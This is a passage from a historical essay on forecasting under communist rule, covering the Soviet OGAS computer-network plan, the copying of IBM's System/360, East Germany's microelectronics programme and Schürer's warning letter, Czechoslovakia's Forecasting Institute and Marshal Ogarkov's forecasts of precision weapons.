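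Her argument also has a weak point, because influence is much harder to show than access, as Shchedrovitskii's career illustrates. In August 1979 he ran a nine-day planning game in a village in the Urals to help local managers improve the supply of consumer goods. The managers were startled to be setting their own goals instead of repeating the party's, but they ended up with a programme of research into the supply problem instead of a way to fix it. He ran nearly a hundred such sessions in the 1980s, which shows that managers wanted them but not that they improved supply.

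The archives partly support Bestuzhev-Lada's account of forecasting's influence. In 1983 the physicist Evgenii Velikhov asked the director of the main institute for mathematical economics why its model of the whole economy was making so little progress. The director answered that linking the material side of the economy to the social side was exceptionally difficult. The economist Stanislav Shatalin added that even good forecasts seemed to have no effect on policy, since investment in housing and social needs kept falling. Shatalin's remark carries more weight than a complaint in a memoir because he made it at the time, to colleagues, about work he was leading.

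In her 2025 chapter, Rindzevičiūtė suggests a reason for such failures that has less to do with dictatorship. Soviet reformers took their model of planning from cybernetics, the study of control through information and feedback, which developed around devices such as anti-aircraft guns that correct their aim instantly. A forecast of a whole society takes months or years to prepare, and ministers often can't wait that long. Democracies face the same problem. Soviet censorship and bureaucracy made it worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

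## The Soviet plan for a national computer network

Cybernetics, which later inspired Soviet planning reformers, was in official disgrace until the mid-1950s. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the subject in 1948 with a book that compared control in machines with control in animals. Soviet ideologists condemned the theory as a bourgeois pseudo-science but let engineers build computers. A small electronic computer, the M-1, was working in Moscow by 1952, and in 1954 a larger one, the Strela, was doing calculations for nuclear physicists.

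In *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, Malinovsky (2010) gives much of the credit for the change to Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer who got hold of Wiener's book in 1952 and decided that the official view was wrong. Kitov wrote an article explaining the new science. He and his allies spent three years defending the article at seminars and revising it before the country's main philosophy journal published it in August 1955.

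Six years later, cybernetics had become respectable enough to serve the party's promise of communism by 1980. In *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how a group of scientists published a collection called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* just in time for the party congress of October 1961. They proposed a national network of computer centres to process economic information and suggest improvements. Biologists, linguists and economists also adopted the language of cybernetics, which gave them a way to escape the rigid habits of Stalinist science.

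### Kitov's two proposals

In January 1959 Kitov, who had been running the Defence Ministry's computer centre for five years, wrote to the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, urging faster development of computers. A commission drafted a resolution based on his letter to make more computers and use them in the economy, and the leadership approved it.

That autumn Kitov went further and proposed a single network of military computer centres that would also manage the civilian economy. The armed forces needed enormous computing power in a war but had little use for it in peacetime, so planners could borrow the spare capacity. *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, a 2009 draft by the historian Benjamin Peters, suggests that Kitov was the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use.

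A Defence Ministry commission reviewed his report, which also sharply criticised the ministry for neglecting computers. The party expelled him and he lost his job. According to Gerovitch, the military didn't want civilian work done on military facilities, while Malinovsky thinks senior officials feared losing power.

Kitov's view of the technology was much the same in January and in the autumn, but in the autumn he also blamed a powerful ministry and asked it to share its machines. His forecast alone had done him no harm, but he was punished for this unwelcome advice. This fits Bestuzhev-Lada's point that Soviet officials heard any description of a problem as an accusation. Kitov was soon working on computers again, as Viktor Glushkov's deputy in Moscow.

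### What OGAS was meant to do

Glushkov was a mathematician who headed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. In November 1962 Aleksei Kosygin, then a deputy prime minister, told him to design a computer system for managing the economy. It later became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "national automated system". Glushkov could visit any ministry or factory, and in 1963 he saw at least a hundred sites, including mines and farms.

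Other specialists wanted large computer centres to which economists would bring their problems in person. Glushkov wanted remote access, because his institute had already processed data sent from a research ship in the Atlantic. Bodrova and Kalinov (2024), in *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation*, describe a network with three tiers:

- a main centre in Moscow
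- 200 centres in other large cities
- about 20,000 local terminals at factories, offices and other places that mattered to the economy.

Economic data would flow up from the local sites, and a user anywhere in the network could retrieve a record from anywhere else after an automatic identity check. Someone in Moscow, for example, could copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok without waiting for the post. Officials would plan and manage production with the help of mathematical models of the economy that used this constant supply of data.

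Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, approved the rest of the design but advised him to leave this out because it would cause controversy. Glushkov proposed it in a separate letter to the Central Committee, which discussed the proposal several times but did not act on it.

He told Kosygin that the programme would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes put together. He estimated that it would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, or about 1.3 billion a year. He expected the first 5 billion to pay for itself within five years, and the whole programme to bring in at least 100 billion within fifteen. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) reports that the government's target for the country's entire output of computing equipment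 in 1970 was 758 million roubles.

Glushkov's forecasts, like those of the ministries, were partly meant to win funding. According to the P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, he estimated in 1962 that the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980 if it kept using paper. That is about 23% a year for eighteen years, and it never happened. Planners who can't keep up with the paperwork can plan in less detail instead of adding staff.

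### How the plan lost its money

Most of the story of the refusal comes from Glushkov himself, who dictated it to his daughter in hospital in January 1982, weeks before he died. Malinovsky, who had worked with him for many years, published it. The archives confirm the main decisions, but Bodrova and Kalinov rely on the same memoir for the names of his chief opponents.

In 1964 a government commission removed the economic models from the plan and kept only the network. Officials burned the discarded pages because they were top secret, and didn't let Glushkov's institute keep a copy. Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, argued that Lenin had founded his agency and that it was doing its job well. The government then gave him the project to rework. His staff spent two years counting the documents that reached regional offices in Arkhangelsk and Nukus, and a new commission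 rejected the result. Gosplan took over and by 1968 had produced only a decree that let each ministry build its own system, with the systems meant to be linked later.

News of ARPANET, an American network linking research computers, revived the idea. Glushkov wrote to Andrei Kirilenko, a member of the Politburo, and begged him not to set up another commission. The leadership set one up anyway in 1969, under Vladimir Kirillin, who later signed the gloomy report of 1979. The commission backed OGAS and proposed a powerful state committee to run it. Glushkov said the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, was the only member he couldn't persuade.

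The Politburo met on 30 September 1970, with both Brezhnev and Kosygin away. Garbuzov told a story about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched the lights on and off, and played music when a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms before considering anything as stupid as a national system. The Politburo approved only a computing department inside Kirillin's existing committee, a research institute and a network of computer centres. It dropped the economic models and the new state committee, so OGAS got neither the money nor the authority that Glushkov thought it needed.

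Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, wondered aloud whether this was a mistake. Glushkov replied that by the second half of the 1970s the economy would be in such trouble that the leadership would have to return to the question. The Politburo didn't punish him for saying so. Kirilenko soon offered to make him Kirillin's first deputy, but Glushkov declined because he expected the reduced programme to fail.

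The economic part of his prediction was right, as Kirillin's 1979 report shows. Whether OGAS would have prevented the trouble is much less certain.

### Why the network failed

Malinovsky believes that officials blocked OGAS because accurate information would have taken away their power. Gerovitch's 2008 article *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network* also treats the technical proposals as political. In a passage quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), he writes that the reformers hoped to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". The burned pages and the advice about electronic money support this view. But the same government planned to install 574 automated management systems between 1966 and 1970, including 28 for whole branches of the economy. Officials were happy to collect data by computer if it stayed in their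 own ministry.

That points to rivalry between ministries, which is central to Peters's explanation. *How Not to Network a Nation* reverses the usual Cold War picture by arguing that ARPANET grew out of state subsidies and cooperation, while Soviet institutions competed with one another like badly regulated firms. This explains why separate systems went ahead and the shared one stalled. Most of the ministries told to adopt a standard factory system from Glushkov's institute also refused, because they already had their own. Glushkov later heard that Garbuzov had won Kosygin over by warning him that the Central Committee would use the proposed state committee to check up on Kosygin's decisions.

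Ministries in democracies also protect their own authority, and Soviet ministries could cooperate when the leadership insisted. Glushkov noted that the heads of the rocket and nuclear programmes had a patron in the Politburo who could settle disputes at once, while he had no such patron.

The country was also short of computers. In 1967 it had 1,470 in use, while the United States had more than 40,000. Keldysh told the leadership that American factories made 22 times as many computers as Soviet ones, with 65 times the computing power. By 1969 good magnetic tape and even paper for punched cards were scarce. Yee (2017), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, quotes Peters as saying that the technology mattered far less than the institutions around it. That may be true of the Politburo's decision, since the plan included building up the computer industry. But the shortages make it doubtful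 that 20,000 sites would have been exchanging data on Glushkov's schedule.

Even with enough machines, planning a whole economy by computer would have been very hard. A model like Gosplan's needs one equation for each product, and the standard way of solving *n* equations takes about *n*³/3 multiplications. The BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the time, could do roughly a million multiplications a second. At that speed, balancing a thousand products would take about six minutes, but balancing a million would take more than 10,000 years.

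The calculation can be shortened because most products use only a few others as inputs. If each of the million products needs 100 inputs, the computer can start from a guess and improve it in repeated passes of 100 million multiplications each. Thirty passes would take less than an hour of arithmetic alone. Getting 100 million accurate figures and keeping them up to date is harder. The BESM-6 machines delivered in 1971 had room for 32,000 words in working memory, so most of the data would have had to be stored on slow tapes. Factories that asked for more supplies than they needed would also have typed the same inflated requests into a terminal. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, published by the Slavic studies association ASEEES, Peters says that technocratic reformers struggled to account for the informal side of the Soviet economy.

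Only the first of these explanations has much to do with constrained forecasting. Secrecy and caution changed what Glushkov put in his plan, and Kitov had suffered for criticising a ministry. Rivalry between ministries didn't keep Glushkov's forecast from the Politburo, which heard it from him in person and chose something else. The Politburo may even have been right to refuse if there were too few computers or the economy was too complicated, though the argument about hens was not a good reason.

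Soviet leaders received some bad advice about computers in the early 1970s. In 1972 a deputy director of the institute that studied the United States argued in *Izvestia*, a leading newspaper, that American demand for computers had fallen. Economists back from trips to America compared computers to a passing fashion, like abstract painting. Glushkov suspected the CIA of spreading these stories but offered no evidence. He also asked the science attaché in Washington to report on how Americans actually used computers. The ambassador sent the report home, and every member of the Politburo received it.

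### The decision to copy IBM

While officials passed the OGAS plan from office to office, the government had to decide which computers to build. Soviet factories made many types that couldn't run one another's programs. The American company IBM had dealt with this problem in 1964 by introducing the System/360, a family of small and large machines that shared software.

In January 1967 a meeting of Soviet specialists chose IBM's System/360 as the model for a new family of computers, later called the Unified System or Ryad ("row"). Glushkov was the only one to object. That October he and Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural family of compatible Soviet computers, wrote to the ministry in charge. They predicted that the IBM design would be obsolete in the 1970s, and that copying it would waste Soviet experience and end the country's computer development. Sergei Lebedev, whose institute had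 built the BESM-6, also warned that cloning would ruin the industry, and argued that the IBM design was unsuitable for very powerful machines.

By December 1969 the choice was between designs from the British firm ICL and the American firm IBM. ICL was offering documents, training and joint work on the next generation of computers, while an American embargo ruled out such help from IBM. Rameev's notes of the decisive meeting record open argument in front of the minister for the radio industry, Valery Kalmykov. Lebedev favoured the British offer. Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, an academician, warned that mastering IBM's operating system would take at least four years. The chief designer, Sergei Krutovskikh, replied that changing course would delay the work by up to two years and that a large model, the R-50, would be ready in 1971. Kalmykov chose the IBM design. The deputy minister who had negotiated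 with ICL resigned, and Rameev asked to leave his post.

The argument may have come too late to matter. Holland (1974) reported in the RAND journal *Soviet Cybernetics Review* (Vol. 4, No. 3) that a senior Soviet official had leaked a decision to follow IBM about ten years earlier.

The winning side had good arguments too. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, gives them in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*. Nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to write a full set of system software, and IBM's already existed. Ordinary bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. Levin adds that the British and American designs were so similar that the quarrel of 1969 mattered little. He also remembers that each Soviet designer believed his own machine had a future, which is a reason to be cautious about both the objectors' forecasts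 and Levin's own.

The supporters' short-term forecasts soon proved too optimistic. In *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026) found that factories made only five of the 20 R-20 machines planned for 1971. The R-20 cost 50% more than an older, faster Soviet machine. Six R-20s delivered in 1972 stood idle because the ministry shipped the new computers without software. The R-50 passed its factory tests a year late. The CIA judged in *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* that the whole programme was at least three years behind schedule.

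In 1991, Rameev compiled figures on when each of the main Soviet computer models went into production, when its nearest IBM equivalent did, and how many of the Soviet machines were still in use at the start of 1989.

| Soviet model | First made | IBM equivalent first made | Gap in years | In use in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1022 | 1974 | 1965 | 9 | 3,396 |
| ES-1033 | 1975 | 1971 | 4 | 1,405 |
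| ES-1035 | 1977 | 1976 | 1 | 1,872 |
| ES-1060 | 1977 | 1973 | 4 | 237 |
| ES-1055 | 1978 | 1971 | 7 | 456 |
| ES-1045 | 1979 | 1978 | 1 | 1,069 |
| ES-1061 | 1980 | 1973 | 7 | 400 |
| ES-1036 | 1983 | 1977 | 6 | 933 |
| ES-1046 | 1984 | 1978 | 6 | 375 |
| ES-1066 and 1086 | 1984 | 1980 | 4 | 43 |

Rameev's table may not be neutral, since he had lost the argument in 1969 and matched the machines by nominal speed alone. Even so, the gap it shows didn't steadily widen, and it averages a little over five years when weighted by the number of machines in use. The most damaging figure, in the first row, is that a quarter of all the country's general-purpose computers in 1989 were of a type equivalent to an IBM machine from 1965.

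The objectors were therefore right that copying would leave the country behind, but wrong about the System/360's design. IBM's later machines, including most of those that Soviet engineers later copied, kept its basic structure and could run its programs. ICL, the partner the objectors preferred, fell further behind IBM. Soviet design also continued at Lebedev's institute, which kept building supercomputers, and at Glushkov's, which developed powerful multiprocessor machines, though factories made very few of them.

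The IBM decision probably didn't end a golden age either. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), the fastest American computers of the late 1960s were only a little over twice as fast as the BESM-6. But Soviet factories made just 17 BESM-6s in 1971, and the huge production gap that Keldysh reported already existed before the first IBM copy left the factory.

The leaders knew about that gap. According to Bodrova and colleagues, they had a fairly full picture from scientists' letters, ministry reports and material from Soviet embassies in the United States, Japan and France, including gloomy forecasts of what would happen if they didn't act. In December 1967 they responded with a decree that ordered new factories and higher output of Soviet designs as well as the new compatible family. In June 1969 a senior party official, Ivan Serbin, told the Central Committee secretary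 in charge that the work was going badly because funding had been cut to little more than a third of what the government had promised.

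## Forecasting institutes in East Germany and Czechoslovakia

East Germany and Czechoslovakia both followed the Soviet Union into official forecasting in the 1960s. Twenty years later, the head of East Germany's planning commission told the country's leaders in a private letter that the economy was in serious trouble. Czechoslovakia's leaders heard the same about their own economy from an institute with a staff of 120, which the government paid for this work.

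### East German prognostics

East Germany had almost no forecasters in the 1950s, because Marxism-Leninism was thought to predict the future already. Karlheinz Steinmüller, a German futurist, writes in his chapter of the book by Bestuzhev-Lada and colleagues that officials needed practical information about coming trends after an economic reform in 1963. Promises of a bright future no longer seemed enough to compete with the West. From 1967 Walter Ulbricht, who led the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED), told the party to use prognostics "to an extent not known before". A party congress declared prognostics a decisive instrument of leadership.

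Party ideologists condemned Western futurology as a bourgeois pseudo-science, but East German publishers brought out one West German example, Fritz Baade's *The Race to the Year 2000*, because Baade expected the East to win. In 1970 the youth newspaper *Junge Welt* asked its readers what they would be doing on 6 January 2000. It invited the winners to a banquet that week in 2000, which took place as planned even though East Germany had ceased to exist more than nine years earlier.

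Forecasting had little effect on policy because officials attached it to long-term planning. Forecasts and plans were supposed to shape each other, but planners were busy with the next four years while forecasters produced optimistic visions of the distant future. An office within the planning system is also badly placed to argue that the plan is wrong. The government's Institute for Prognostics soon closed, and researchers elsewhere mostly wrote about the philosophy and methods of forecasting, which was the safe subject in Moscow too.

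Prognostics faded out around 1972. Ulbricht had promised to overtake capitalism without first catching up with it, and by then it was obvious that East German industry couldn't. Erich Honecker, who replaced him in 1971, cut investment in high technology and spent more on living standards. When *The Limits to Growth* then appeared, the official press rejected it as doomsday thinking, while academics passed it around. Prognostics lost Ulbricht's support, and it lost credibility largely because its forecasts had been too optimistic. No leader silenced forecasters for bringing bad news during this decline.

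Political constraint became more obvious in the 1980s. The authorities classified studies whose results the leaders disliked, including some on right-wing extremism among young people, and denied visible environmental problems. The public could still read the economist Erich Hanke's 1984 calculation that communism would arrive when every family earned about 5,000 marks a month, some time between 2020 and 2030. Steinmüller doesn't blame the regime for everything, since futures studies also struggled for acceptance at West German universities. The lack of a lasting institute in East Germany is therefore weak evidence that dictatorship prevented one.

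### The bet on microelectronics

Honecker's retreat from high technology ended in the later 1970s, when the leadership decided to build up East Germany's own microelectronics industry. The country depended on selling machinery abroad. According to the DDR Museum in Berlin, outdated electronics made those machines hard to sell once customers expected computer-aided design and manufacturing, and buying modern electronics from the West cut into profits.

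In 1986 the SED predicted that the next generation of East German chipmaking equipment would match an advanced international level in the early 1990s and handle four-megabit memory chips. East German factories did not begin series production of 64-kilobit chips, which hold one sixty-fourth as much, until 1987. In February 1988 Honecker told party officials that the country would have had no chance of keeping up without its own chip industry.

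Two months later Gerhard Schürer, who chaired the State Planning Commission, sent Honecker a personal letter proposing to slow the programme. Chronik der Mauer's *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988* (1988) contains the letter and the reply. Schürer wrote that investment in microelectronics came to about 15 billion marks for 1986–90, and that introducing computers and computer-aided design took another 10 billion. He added that socialist countries paid more than world prices for East German electronics, but that the goods sold in the West only with large state subsidies.

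He proposed to keep the programme but modernise the existing factories, share more of the work with the Soviet Union, and build no new plants for the time being. The money would go instead to makers of textile, printing and food-processing machinery, who had good prospects abroad but could barely afford to replace their worn-out equipment.

Schürer also wanted to test every project against world prices. Planners had received a proposal for an East German video recorder that would need imported parts worth 800 valuta marks in 1990, although a complete foreign recorder cost 450 to 500. A valuta mark was the accounting unit for foreign trade and equalled a West German mark. A plant at Schwedt, built for 1.6 billion marks, used inputs worth 960 valuta marks to make a tonne of animal feed, while importing the equivalent cost 500 to 600.

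Schürer was still careful. He mentioned a strained balance of payments but didn't give the country's total debt to the West, and he closed by calling his proposals ideas for discussion, not agreed measures. The archive's introduction to Schürer (1988), *Schreiben Gerhard Schürers an Erich Honecker mit Überlegungen zum Volkswirtschaftsplan 1989*, explains this caution as protection against a charge of "faction-building", or organising with others against the party line. A critic was therefore safest when nobody appeared to agree with him, although several experts who had reached the same conclusion separately would have been far more persuasive.

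### The reply to Schürer

Honecker passed the letter for "checking" to Günter Mittag, the party's secretary for the economy, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of secret police files. Schürer had criticised Mittag's own policy. Mittag finished the check in a week. He objected mainly that Schürer's ideas would call the decisions of two party congresses into question. He found it "incomprehensible and wrong" to hold back microelectronics for the sake of other machinery, and his reply to Honecker quoted Honecker's own February speech in support.

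Mittag had some real arguments too. The Soviet Union had promised East Germany components worth 607 million marks in 1987 but delivered only 363 million marks' worth. Schürer himself was asking to buy another 59 million valuta marks' worth from the West. A country with such an unreliable supplier has some reason to make its own chips, even at a loss. Mittag also accepted the figures for the feed plant, agreed that the video recorder was uneconomic, and corrected several of Schürer's other numbers.

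His export figures for 1987 and 1988 show how much East Germany earned abroad for goods worth 100 marks at home.

| Exports | Market | Earnings per 100 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Robotron computers | Socialist | 442 |
| Integrated circuits | Socialist | 202 |
| All electrical and electronic goods | Socialist | 133 |
| Equipment for printing chip patterns | Non-socialist | 294 |
| All electrical and electronic goods | Non-socialist | 95 |
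| Typewriters with text memory | Non-socialist | 63 |

Mittag took this as proof that the programme had paid off. The figures fit Schürer's account at least as well, since most of the profit came from allies who paid above the world price. Integrated circuits sold to socialist countries yielded a gain of only 94.7 million marks in 1987, while investment in microelectronics averaged about 3 billion a year. Computers earned much more, but the average electrical product lost money on the open market. Mittag's answer was to make East Germany the sole supplier of some products, so that its socialist partners would depend on it.

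The joint plan with those partners was incomplete. Mittag reported that a factory for one-megabit chips needed 84 types of equipment. East Germany had agreed to develop 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33 and other socialist countries 7, which leaves 15 unaccounted for.

Honecker circulated Mittag's paper to the whole Politburo, with Schürer's letter attached. Stasi-Mediathek reports that the members responsible for the economy had approved the paper in advance. Schürer presented his criticism in person, but Mittag blamed all the problems on the Planning Commission, Honecker agreed, and the matter was closed. The secret police chief, Erich Mielke, knew how precarious the economy was, but this did not shake Honecker's trust in Mittag.

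Schürer's personal penalty was mild, and he kept his job. But Mittag advised the commission's 2,000 employees, 1,768 of them party members, to start from the party's decisions in future and improve their political work. As in Wintrobe's dilemma, questioning the cost of Honecker's programme was treated as doubting the party.

### What the chips cost

On 12 September 1988, engineers from Carl Zeiss Jena presented Honecker with the U61000, a one-megabit memory chip. This was a considerable achievement for a country under a Western technology embargo, but one working chip did not show that a factory could make it at a competitive price. The SED was still speeding up the programme in 1989, when its Politburo reported that a Dresden firm would deliver a clean room for making four-megabit chips by the country's fortieth anniversary that October, two years early (SED, 1989).

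Schürer reported the cost of microelectronics to the Politburo after Honecker had fallen. In a crisis analysis of 30 October 1989 (available from Germany's federal agency for civic education, bpb, 1989), he wrote that East German microelectronic products cost several times the international level. Using them at home and exporting them required subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year. The state was therefore spending about as much on subsidizing the products as on building the industry.

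Microelectronics didn't bankrupt East Germany by itself. It took 3 billion marks a year, roughly 7% of industrial investment. That share is based on Mittag's figures for 1988, which put energy investment at 12.1 billion marks, or 28.1% of all investment in industry, implying a total of about 43 billion. The leaders were right that chips would transform manufacturing, but they misjudged what a small country could afford to make for itself, a question Schürer had raised.

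After the collapse, the party blamed its former leaders. Now called the SED-PDS (1989), it told a special congress that letters from Mittag to Honecker had often replaced Politburo decisions and took effect once Honecker wrote "agreed" on them. Delegates had a motive to blame two disgraced men, but the handling of Schürer's letter suggests that they did not invent the charge.

Secrecy had also kept the facts from people who could have used them. In a Central Committee discussion published by the SED (1989), a speaker from the sciences said that researchers who worked with industry had noticed the strain but had not remotely suspected how serious it was. He added that achievements in microelectronics had helped modernise the rest of the economy only to a limited extent.

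### Automation and freedom in Czechoslovakia

Czechoslovak forecasters began with a much bolder question about how automation would change socialism. In 1965 the party leadership approved a research team at the Academy of Sciences under the philosopher Radovan Richta. The team planned a brief report on the urgent questions that new science and technology raised, but it grew into a book, *Civilization at the Crossroads* (1968). More than sixty researchers contributed, according to Public Seminar, an American magazine.

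Richta divided the history of technology into three stages: the tool, the machine and automation (Sirůček, *The scientific and technical revolution and post-industrial socialism by Radovan Richta*). According to the historian Vítězslav Sommer in *Towards the Expert Governance* (2016), Richta's team expected science to become a productive force in its own right in the last stage. Automated production and much better planning would free people from manual labour and leave them time to develop their abilities. The team drew on Marx, but also on Western writers about industrial society, including Daniel Bell.

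According to the forecast, an economy of this kind would need more people to take part in decisions and would have to give individuals more freedom. This made the book useful to reformers, and Richta contributed to the Action Programme, the Communist Party's official reform plan of 1968.

The team was broadly right that science and automation would become more important in industrial economies. Its hopes for socialism look much less accurate, given how much manual work Kirillin still found in the Soviet Union in 1979, though Western writers such as Bell had also been optimistic. The full forecast was never tested because the Soviet invasion ended the political reforms it called for.

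The purges that followed were especially harsh in the social sciences. Scholars who kept their posts had to denounce the reforms and watch one another. The new leaders still wanted expert advice, so they narrowed forecasting rather than abolishing it. Forecasters moved from Richta's broad questions about work and human development to processing economic data for the central plan. Sommer argues that the change went fairly smoothly because the reformers had also believed that experts could organise society scientifically. That belief suited an authoritarian government well enough once the reformers' democratic aims were dropped.

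Richta adapted too, and remained director of the Academy's Institute of Philosophy and Sociology. But the first large forecast he led under the new regime, *Czechoslovakia 2000*, already described the dismal state of the economy when it went to the country's highest authorities in 1981.

### The Forecasting Institute

The government next tried spreading the work among many institutions. According to Studený's *Die Prognostik als Weg aus der Krise*, most of them knew little about forecasting and saw it as a distraction from their real work. The results were therefore poor, and the government accepted them only reluctantly.

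In 1983 the Academy took the work back under Richta, who died the same year. His successor, Valtr Komárek, was an economist who had studied in Moscow, advised Che Guevara in Cuba, and helped prepare the economic reforms of 1968. The authorities had punished him for the reforms by moving him to the federal price office. He knew the prime minister, Lubomír Štrougal, who was open to change. Komárek's office began in 1984 with 12 people, became a full institute in 1986, and had a staff of 120 by 1988. The staff, which included the economists Václav Klaus and Vladimír Dlouhý, had widely varying views on reform.

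Their main task was a Comprehensive Forecast of the country's scientific, economic and social development up to 2010. The Comprehensive Forecast attributed the slow rise in living standards to neglect of the market, heavy bureaucracy and weak democratic control of public services. It predicted that removing these barriers would raise living standards at practically no extra cost to society. This was remarkably frank criticism of the system. The prediction proved too optimistic, since the move to a market economy brought its own crisis in the 1990s, though under a reform that many of the forecasters opposed.

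The federal government and the party's Presidium, its top decision-making body, received the forecast in the second half of 1988. Komárek had removed a long chapter of solutions to avoid accusations that his views weren't socialist. The leaders called the analysis useful but complained that it offered no way out of the crisis. The institute then restored the chapter without its most controversial passages. It had kept the solutions general because concrete proposals would have been easier to reject, but the leaders objected that they were too general and asked for more detail.

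When the institute submitted its proposals in February 1989, party hardliners and several industrial ministries attacked them at a meeting of the party's economic commission. The critics' only alternative was old reforms that had already failed. According to Studený, the institute's work still forced the authorities to take a position on reform and encouraged part of the planning commission to move towards the institute's views.

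The full forecast was meant for the leadership, and a version for general readers came out only in 1990. The institute's staff were much more open about their opinions, publishing critical articles in official newspapers and sometimes appearing on television. Komárek's *K prognóze ČSSR* (1989) discussed the forecast in *Nová mysl*, the party's theoretical journal. Sommer writes in *Forecasting the Post-Socialist Future* that the Czechoslovak public was "enthralled" by prognostics in the late 1980s.

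Forecasters without official backing had a harder time, as František Petrášek describes in his chapter of the book by Bestuzhev-Lada and colleagues. In the 1970s members of an unofficial futurological society built computer models for industry, farming and water management, and worked with institutes whose managers would accept the political risk. Forecasters whose results differed from the official ones often lost their jobs. From 1985 more than a hundred intellectuals met twice a month to discuss alternatives to the political situation. The authorities banned the meetings in 1987, while the official institute was growing, but the organisers resumed public conferences a year later.

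Komárek's institute did not want competition either. It asked the authorities to exclude from the next forecast other institutes that had taken part in the earlier one, especially those with links to the hardliners. Meanwhile, the party leader, Miloš Jakeš, planned his own team of experts because almost every official reform proposal came from Komárek's people. Jakeš wanted this team to water down the institute's conclusions, although having two rival groups would have looked like pluralistic forecasting.

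### Why Prague listened longer than East Berlin

Honecker received an unrequested warning about a programme closely tied to his own name and gave it to the man in charge of that programme. The Czechoslovak leaders asked for a forecast, read it, and asked for a more detailed one. A general account of economic decline was easier for them to hear because it didn't single out one man's project. The remedies were more dangerous because they resembled the reforms of 1968, and the hardliners owed their position to the defeat of those reforms.

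East Germany needed someone other than Mittag to check Schürer's figures, and a rule that let other officials support Schürer openly. Czechoslovakia's leaders already had a frank diagnosis but were unwilling to act on it, though Komárek's cuts also gave them a fair excuse for sending the forecast back.

Czechoslovak leaders had only nine months between the detailed proposals and the revolution, and given more time they might have acted on some of the proposals, as the Soviet leadership had on some of Kirillin's. East Germany's leaders had eighteen months after Schürer's letter, and in that time they accelerated the programme.

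### From forecasters to ministers

Štrougal lost his post at the end of 1988, which left the institute without its most powerful protector. When mass protests began in November 1989, Komárek hesitated for a few days, but his younger colleagues pushed the institute into supporting the revolution. The main opposition movement, Civic Forum, had no economists of its own and welcomed them, and people stuck thank-you notes to the institute's door.

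In the first government without a Communist majority, Komárek became a deputy prime minister, Klaus finance minister and Dlouhý economy minister. Several of their colleagues also took ministries or senior posts. Candid forecasting had done little to change the old government's policies, but it had given a group of critics salaries, data and a public reputation, and they were ready when the government fell. That reputation should be treated with some caution. *The Forecasting Institute and the Betrayed Revolution* (Studený) describes how Czech newspapers later turned the institute into a subplot of their arguments about the revolution, and the staff had been keen to appear as experts whom the Communists had suppressed.

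Once in power, the forecasters disagreed about how to reform the economy. Klaus wanted to open it quickly and privatise firms by distributing vouchers to citizens. A group around František Vlasák, a Czech deputy prime minister, preferred a slower opening and direct sales, and criticised Klaus from the institute. They warned of a deep crisis, but Klaus was popular and presented their ideas as outdated and communist. According to Studený, Klaus's team treated its own economics as the only correct kind and dismissed its opponents' forecasts as mere politics.

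Klaus's opponents could at least publish their warnings without losing their freedom. Members of parliament asked the Academy's economists, including those at the Forecasting Institute, to assess the reform, but the assessments had little influence. The Academy's new leaders wanted to keep science out of politics and regarded prognostics as a relic of central planning, and the institute closed in 1993.

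## Soviet military forecasts of precision weapons and missile defence

Soviet officers and weapons scientists forecast new technology better than the civilian planners in Moscow, East Berlin and Prague. From the late 1970s the General Staff, which planned the country's wars, expected sensors, computers and accurate missiles to transform fighting between large armies. After 1983, Soviet physicists correctly judged that the United States could not soon build a shield against nuclear missiles. Both forecasts count against the simple claim that repressive governments can't forecast new technology.

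### What Ogarkov predicted

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov was chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces his ideas through articles and books dating back to 1971, when he was already urging officers to spot new technology early. In 1981 he wrote that the main weapons systems were changing every ten to twelve years. By 1983 he was listing the conventional weapons he thought would matter most: precision weapons, "reconnaissance-strike complexes", and weapons based on "new physical principles", a Soviet phrase that covered lasers and particle beams.

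A reconnaissance-strike complex is a network of sensors, command posts and long-range weapons. Krepinevich (2002) explains in *The Military-Technical Revolution* that such a network could in theory hit many kinds of targets at long range with great accuracy. It has to work fast because targets move. A tank column travelling at 20 kilometres an hour will be 10 kilometres from its reported position after half an hour, but less than 700 metres away after two minutes.

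Accuracy matters even more. Suppose a bomb must land within 10 metres of a bunker to destroy it. If half the bombs land within 100 metres of the aiming point, an air force needs about 100 bombs for an even chance of destroying it (assuming the misses follow a bell curve in every direction). If half land within 10 metres, one bomb gives the same chance.

A nuclear warhead can also make up for poor aim. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, recalled in interviews for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull) that an early Soviet intercontinental missile missed by two or three kilometres and carried warheads of up to 8 or 10 megatons. Much more accurate weapons could use conventional explosives for some jobs that had required nuclear warheads.

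Ogarkov said so publicly in a May 1984 interview with the armed forces' newspaper, *Red Star*. He argued that conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction, and that their growing range would draw whole countries into the fighting at once. The opening operations of a war would therefore matter far more than before. He also said neither side could now destroy the other's nuclear missiles in a single strike, so any attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in return.

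He was much too optimistic about the more exotic weapons. He told *Red Star* that they would appear in the near future and that it would be a serious mistake to ignore them. Eight years later, Danilevich still found it hard to say when or whether they would appear.

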